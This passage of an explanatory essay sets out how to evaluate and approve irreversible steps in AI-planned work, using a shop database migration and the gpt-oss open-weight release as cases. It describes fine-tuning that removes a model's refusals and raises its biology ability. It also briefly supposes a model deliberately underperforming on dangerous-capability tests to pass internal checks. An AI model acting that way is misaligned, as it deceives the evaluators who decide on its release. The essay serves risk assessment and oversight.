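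Such a proof could show that a segment ends in a covered state if the world behaves as the model predicts. That is the weaker of the two requirements at the level crossing, and it adds no fallback in the middle of the segment. The proof also doesn't cover failures missing from the model, such as the jammed elevator that the V1 calculation left out. Drexler's post doesn't discuss irreversible steps. His monitors can revise a plan between steps, but after an irreversible one the revision may come too late.

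### Forbid, redesign, split or approve

An evaluator who finds a gap in a plan can forbid the segment, redesign it, split it, or approve it as a declared exception.

Suppose an online shop is moving its orders to a new database, and an AI planner has written the plan. The shop wants to keep every paid order and close for at most two hours. Copying the existing orders is safe, because the old database keeps running until the copy has passed its checks. The one-way step is taking the first order in the new database. The old database cannot store orders in the new format, so going back after that would lose orders.

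The engineers have written a return program that converts new orders back to the old format. It works on made-up orders, but the engineers won't rely on it until it has converted 100 real ones, which will exist only after the switch. At night the shop receives two orders a minute, so collecting 100 takes 50 minutes, and checking them takes 10 more. For that hour, the shop has no fallback if the new database garbles its orders.

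Forbidding the switch would also carry a growing risk, because the shop would stay on the old database, whose maker will stop issuing security fixes in three weeks.

A redesign could remove the gap by having a program write every order to both databases from the start, so the shop could go back at any time. The engineers estimate that this would take two months to build. If the fixes were due to end in six months, the evaluator should send the plan back.

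Splitting the plan keeps the exception small. The copying and testing become ordinary segments, which anyone can stop, and only the switch needs special approval. The boundaries between segments have to lie in covered states, because pausing halfway through the hour to ask for approval would mean waiting for an answer with no fallback.

The evaluator can also choose the time of day. At midday the shop receives 20 orders a minute, so the gap would last only 15 minutes, but it would expose 300 orders. The hour-long gap at night would expose 120. The midday gap would be more harmful even though it is shorter, because the number of orders at risk matters more than the time.

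### What an exception should record

If the shop goes ahead, the approver needs something more specific than "approve the migration". With a similar aim, *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes turning loosely stated human purposes into documents that people can inspect and that bind what an agent does.

The record below is inferred from practices in other fields, which the middle column names, rather than taken from their proposal, or from Drexler's or Dalrymple's. It is untested on AI agents.

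| Field | Similar practice | Entry for the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback that ends | Point of safe return on the Antarctic flight | Going back to the old database without losing orders. Ends with the first order in the new one |
| Failures considered | V1, which assumes an engine failure | The new database garbles, loses or refuses orders. Excluded: theft of data, faults at the payment company |
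| Why the gap remains | European approval for single-engine flights over remote areas | Writing to both databases needs two months, and security fixes end in three weeks |
| Entry checks | Weather report before the point of safe return | In the last 15 minutes: order counts and total value match in both databases, the return program converts 500 made-up orders, and the engineer on duty answers the phone |
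| Maximum duration | Repair limits at nuclear plants | 75 minutes from the first order |
| Covered state at the end | Helicopter exposure ending by 200 feet | The return program has converted 100 real orders without a difference, and the old database stays available for 30 days |
| Approver | Aviation regulator approving an operator | The head of operations, for one named night between 02:00 and 04:00 |
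| If something goes wrong | Captain's briefing before takeoff | Close the shop, copy the new database, change nothing in either one, and phone the engineer |

The entry checks have to be recent. A short script should compare the orders in the two databases field by field, so nobody has to rely on the planner's own report.

A separate, single-purpose timer can enforce the maximum duration by closing the shop after 75 minutes, even if the executor has crashed. This is a simple backup controller. The executor should have no permission to reset the timer or delete the old database.

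The time limit also caps the damage. The shop takes about 150 orders in 75 minutes, so if each lost order costs $50 to put right (a refund, a phone call and a voucher), the worst loss is about $7,500. The older orders are still safe in the old database.

Closing the shop doesn't restore a fallback for the orders already taken, but it stops more from coming in. For some problems, though, closing is the wrong response. If the executor merely loses contact with the approver after 30 minutes, it should carry on, because the nearest covered state is at the end of the segment and stopping would leave 60 orders stranded. The approver has to decide this beforehand, as the bombers' commanders did for a missing message.

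### A release that nobody can recall

In August 2025 OpenAI took a different kind of one-way step when it published the *weights* of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model, copy it and *fine-tune* it (train it further).

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could then remove the model's refusals or train it to do harm, and that OpenAI could no longer add safeguards or revoke access. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it.

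A company that keeps its weights private has a fallback. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned their accounts.

OpenAI therefore had to do its checking before the release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's model as dangerous as an attacker could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. Other developers had usually tested how often the version they were about to release refused dangerous requests.

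They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired answers, in two ways:

- To remove refusals, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it lost little general ability.
- To raise its abilities, they trained one version on biology with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges with a computer terminal. For the biology version, another OpenAI model, o3, put deliberate errors into laboratory protocols, and gpt-oss learned to find them.

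OpenAI compared the results with its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table combines results from the paper and the model card, which define the expert scores slightly differently.

| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss after the training |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above |
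| Virology troubleshooting | 40% | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% | Below |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below |

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. No model broke into any of the five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, misused tools and giving up too early, problems that training on hacking challenges didn't fix.

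On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a private model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High capability level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models but would not significantly advance it. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

### How good were the checks?

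OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned model. None of the reviewers repeated the training because, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, it required too many resources.

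METR (2025) judged that OpenAI had carried out five of its six urgent recommendations. The sixth was to set clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI answered that it had registered thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. Choosing thresholds beforehand is good practice, as with V1, but outsiders cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to them.

The answer may have depended on very few tests. METR noted that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests and scored below them only on the test on published protocols. Another recommendation was to drop this test from the thresholds because it covers laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a gap in what the tests measured.

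METR's review was also narrow. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 working days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider richer actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result.

The margins on the hands-on knowledge test are about as small as the noise, and they have led to different impressions. Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3, while the model card, which used a slightly later version of gpt-oss, puts o3 ahead. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses that the gap was only 1.2 points and that the best models were within five points of the experts.

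Comparing gpt-oss with other open models has a further weakness, because the method makes a release look safer whenever a competitor has just released something similar. When SecureBio did its tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model SecureBio knew of. Two stronger open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still testing, and against those the advantage largely disappeared. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of the other models, so they probably underestimated them. They also warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even though no single one adds much. A risk budget that applies to each takeoff but not to the whole year has the same problem.

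The record proposed for the migration shows what was missing. OpenAI did not use such a form, and the entries below are inferred from its documents.

| Field | The gpt-oss release |
|---|---|
| Fallback that ends | Cutting off users or repairing the safeguards |
| Failures considered | Someone fine-tunes the model for biological or cyber attacks |
| Entry checks | OpenAI's own attempt to do so, with outside review of the method |
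| Maximum duration | None |
| Covered state at the end | None |
| Approver | OpenAI, after a review by its Safety Advisory Group |
| If something goes wrong | OpenAI can do nothing about copies that people already have |

Because the exposure never ends, the entry checks have to provide nearly all the protection. Those checks measured what an attacker could do with 2025 methods, but the weights will still be available when methods improve. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls such tests necessary before any open release. It recommends that they cover more than fine-tuning, including merging the model with others and editing its weights directly, because current safeguards typically fail against this range of modifications.

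Another developer, Thinking Machines, has proposed a way to split the step. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) combines safety tests with staged releases, and at each stage a company chooses the most open option that the evidence supports. For instance, it might first offer a model only through its own servers, so that it can still withdraw the model. Stages help if the company learns something between them, but releasing the weights at the last stage is still irreversible.

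Refusing to release a segment has drawbacks too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, closed models blocked some of Hugging Face's work on the break-in because their safeguards mistook it for an attack. According to CBS News, the company used open models instead.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates, with much uncertainty, that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. It still argues that releasing them is probably beneficial, because outside researchers could use them to reduce the risk of AI systems escaping human control. A commenter replied that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models. The estimates of harm and benefit are both so uncertain that the argument is a poor basis for one company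 to accept such a risk on everyone's behalf, and the essay doesn't recommend campaigning for release.

### Where the aviation comparison fails

Regulators could allow a twin-engined helicopter nine seconds of exposure because they knew from long service records that an engine fails about once in 100,000 hours. An engine also doesn't become less reliable because the pilot has chosen a route that has no fallback for part of the way. We have no comparable record for an AI planner, and we can't assume that its chance of failure is independent of the plan it chooses.

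Estimating a failure rate well takes many trials. If a system succeeds *n* times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Showing that a planner fails less than once in 1,000 segments would take about 3,000 successes in a row, and matching a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. A company may replace its order database only once in ten years, and by the next replacement it will also have replaced the AI model.

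An evaluator should catch some of the planner's errors, but the two may make the same ones:

P(flawed plan approved) = P(planner makes the error) × P(evaluator misses it, given that the planner made it)

Suppose the planner makes a serious error in 5 percent of plans, and the evaluator misses 10 percent of serious errors in general. If it misses this planner's errors at the same rate, 0.5 percent of plans will contain an undetected serious error. But if both are versions of the same model, the evaluator might miss 60 percent of this planner's errors, and the figure would be 3 percent.

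Choosing among many plans can make this much worse. Suppose the planner writes 100 plans, and five are flawed because they omit a slow check. The evaluator has a 10 percent chance of missing each flaw. If it picked at random among the plans that pass, it would pick a flawed one about once in 200 times. But the flawed plans are faster, so if it picks the fastest, it will choose a flawed plan whenever at least one passes, which happens 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Drexler's model relies on generating many proposals and discarding most of them, so it needs evaluators that look for missing steps before they compare speed or cost.

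Errors may also be most common where there is no fallback. Airline crews rehearse the V1 decision and make it on every takeoff, but an irreversible step in a company's plan is often something that nobody there has done before. A model, unlike an engine, might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or well on a test of reliability. A commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* feared that a dangerous model could pass a company's internal tests in this way and that the company would then publish it.

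Aviation's figures also include guesses. In the CAA's worked example, the probabilities of a bad landing were mostly judgement, but they were multiplied by a measured engine failure rate so small that even a pessimistic guess left a small risk. If a planner's error rate might be anywhere between one in ten and one in 1,000, there is no small measured rate to keep the risk low.

A better reply is to separate the failures. Disks break and networks go down whoever wrote the plan, and their operators often have records. For these, the approver can multiply the failure rate by the exposure time, as regulators do for engines. The planner's own errors need a different treatment, and three measures are available:

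- *Simple checks.* A script that adds up the orders in two databases has no training data in common with the planner. It can still contain mistakes, but they are unlikely to be the same ones.
- *Rehearsal.* An executor can run the migration on a copy as often as the company likes. Three hundred rehearsals without a failure would suggest an error rate below about 1 percent, though only for faults that the copy can reproduce. Real customers do things that no rehearsal includes.
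- *A ceiling on the damage.* The shop can lose at most about $7,500, far less than two months of engineering would cost. Approving the switch would be reasonable on cost alone even if failure were certain, so the approver doesn't need to know the planner's error rate.

The ceiling is the most useful of these, but it depends on the time limit working and on the damage staying inside the segment. If the new database also sent wrong instructions to a warehouse that ships medicines, $50 an order would understate the damage. For published weights, nobody can estimate a ceiling, which is why so much depended on a few biology tests.

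An evaluator should refuse a segment if the damage it could cause has no known limit and nobody can rehearse it realistically, even when the calculated risk looks small. An estimate of one in a million is weak evidence of safety if it comes from the same model that wrote the plan.
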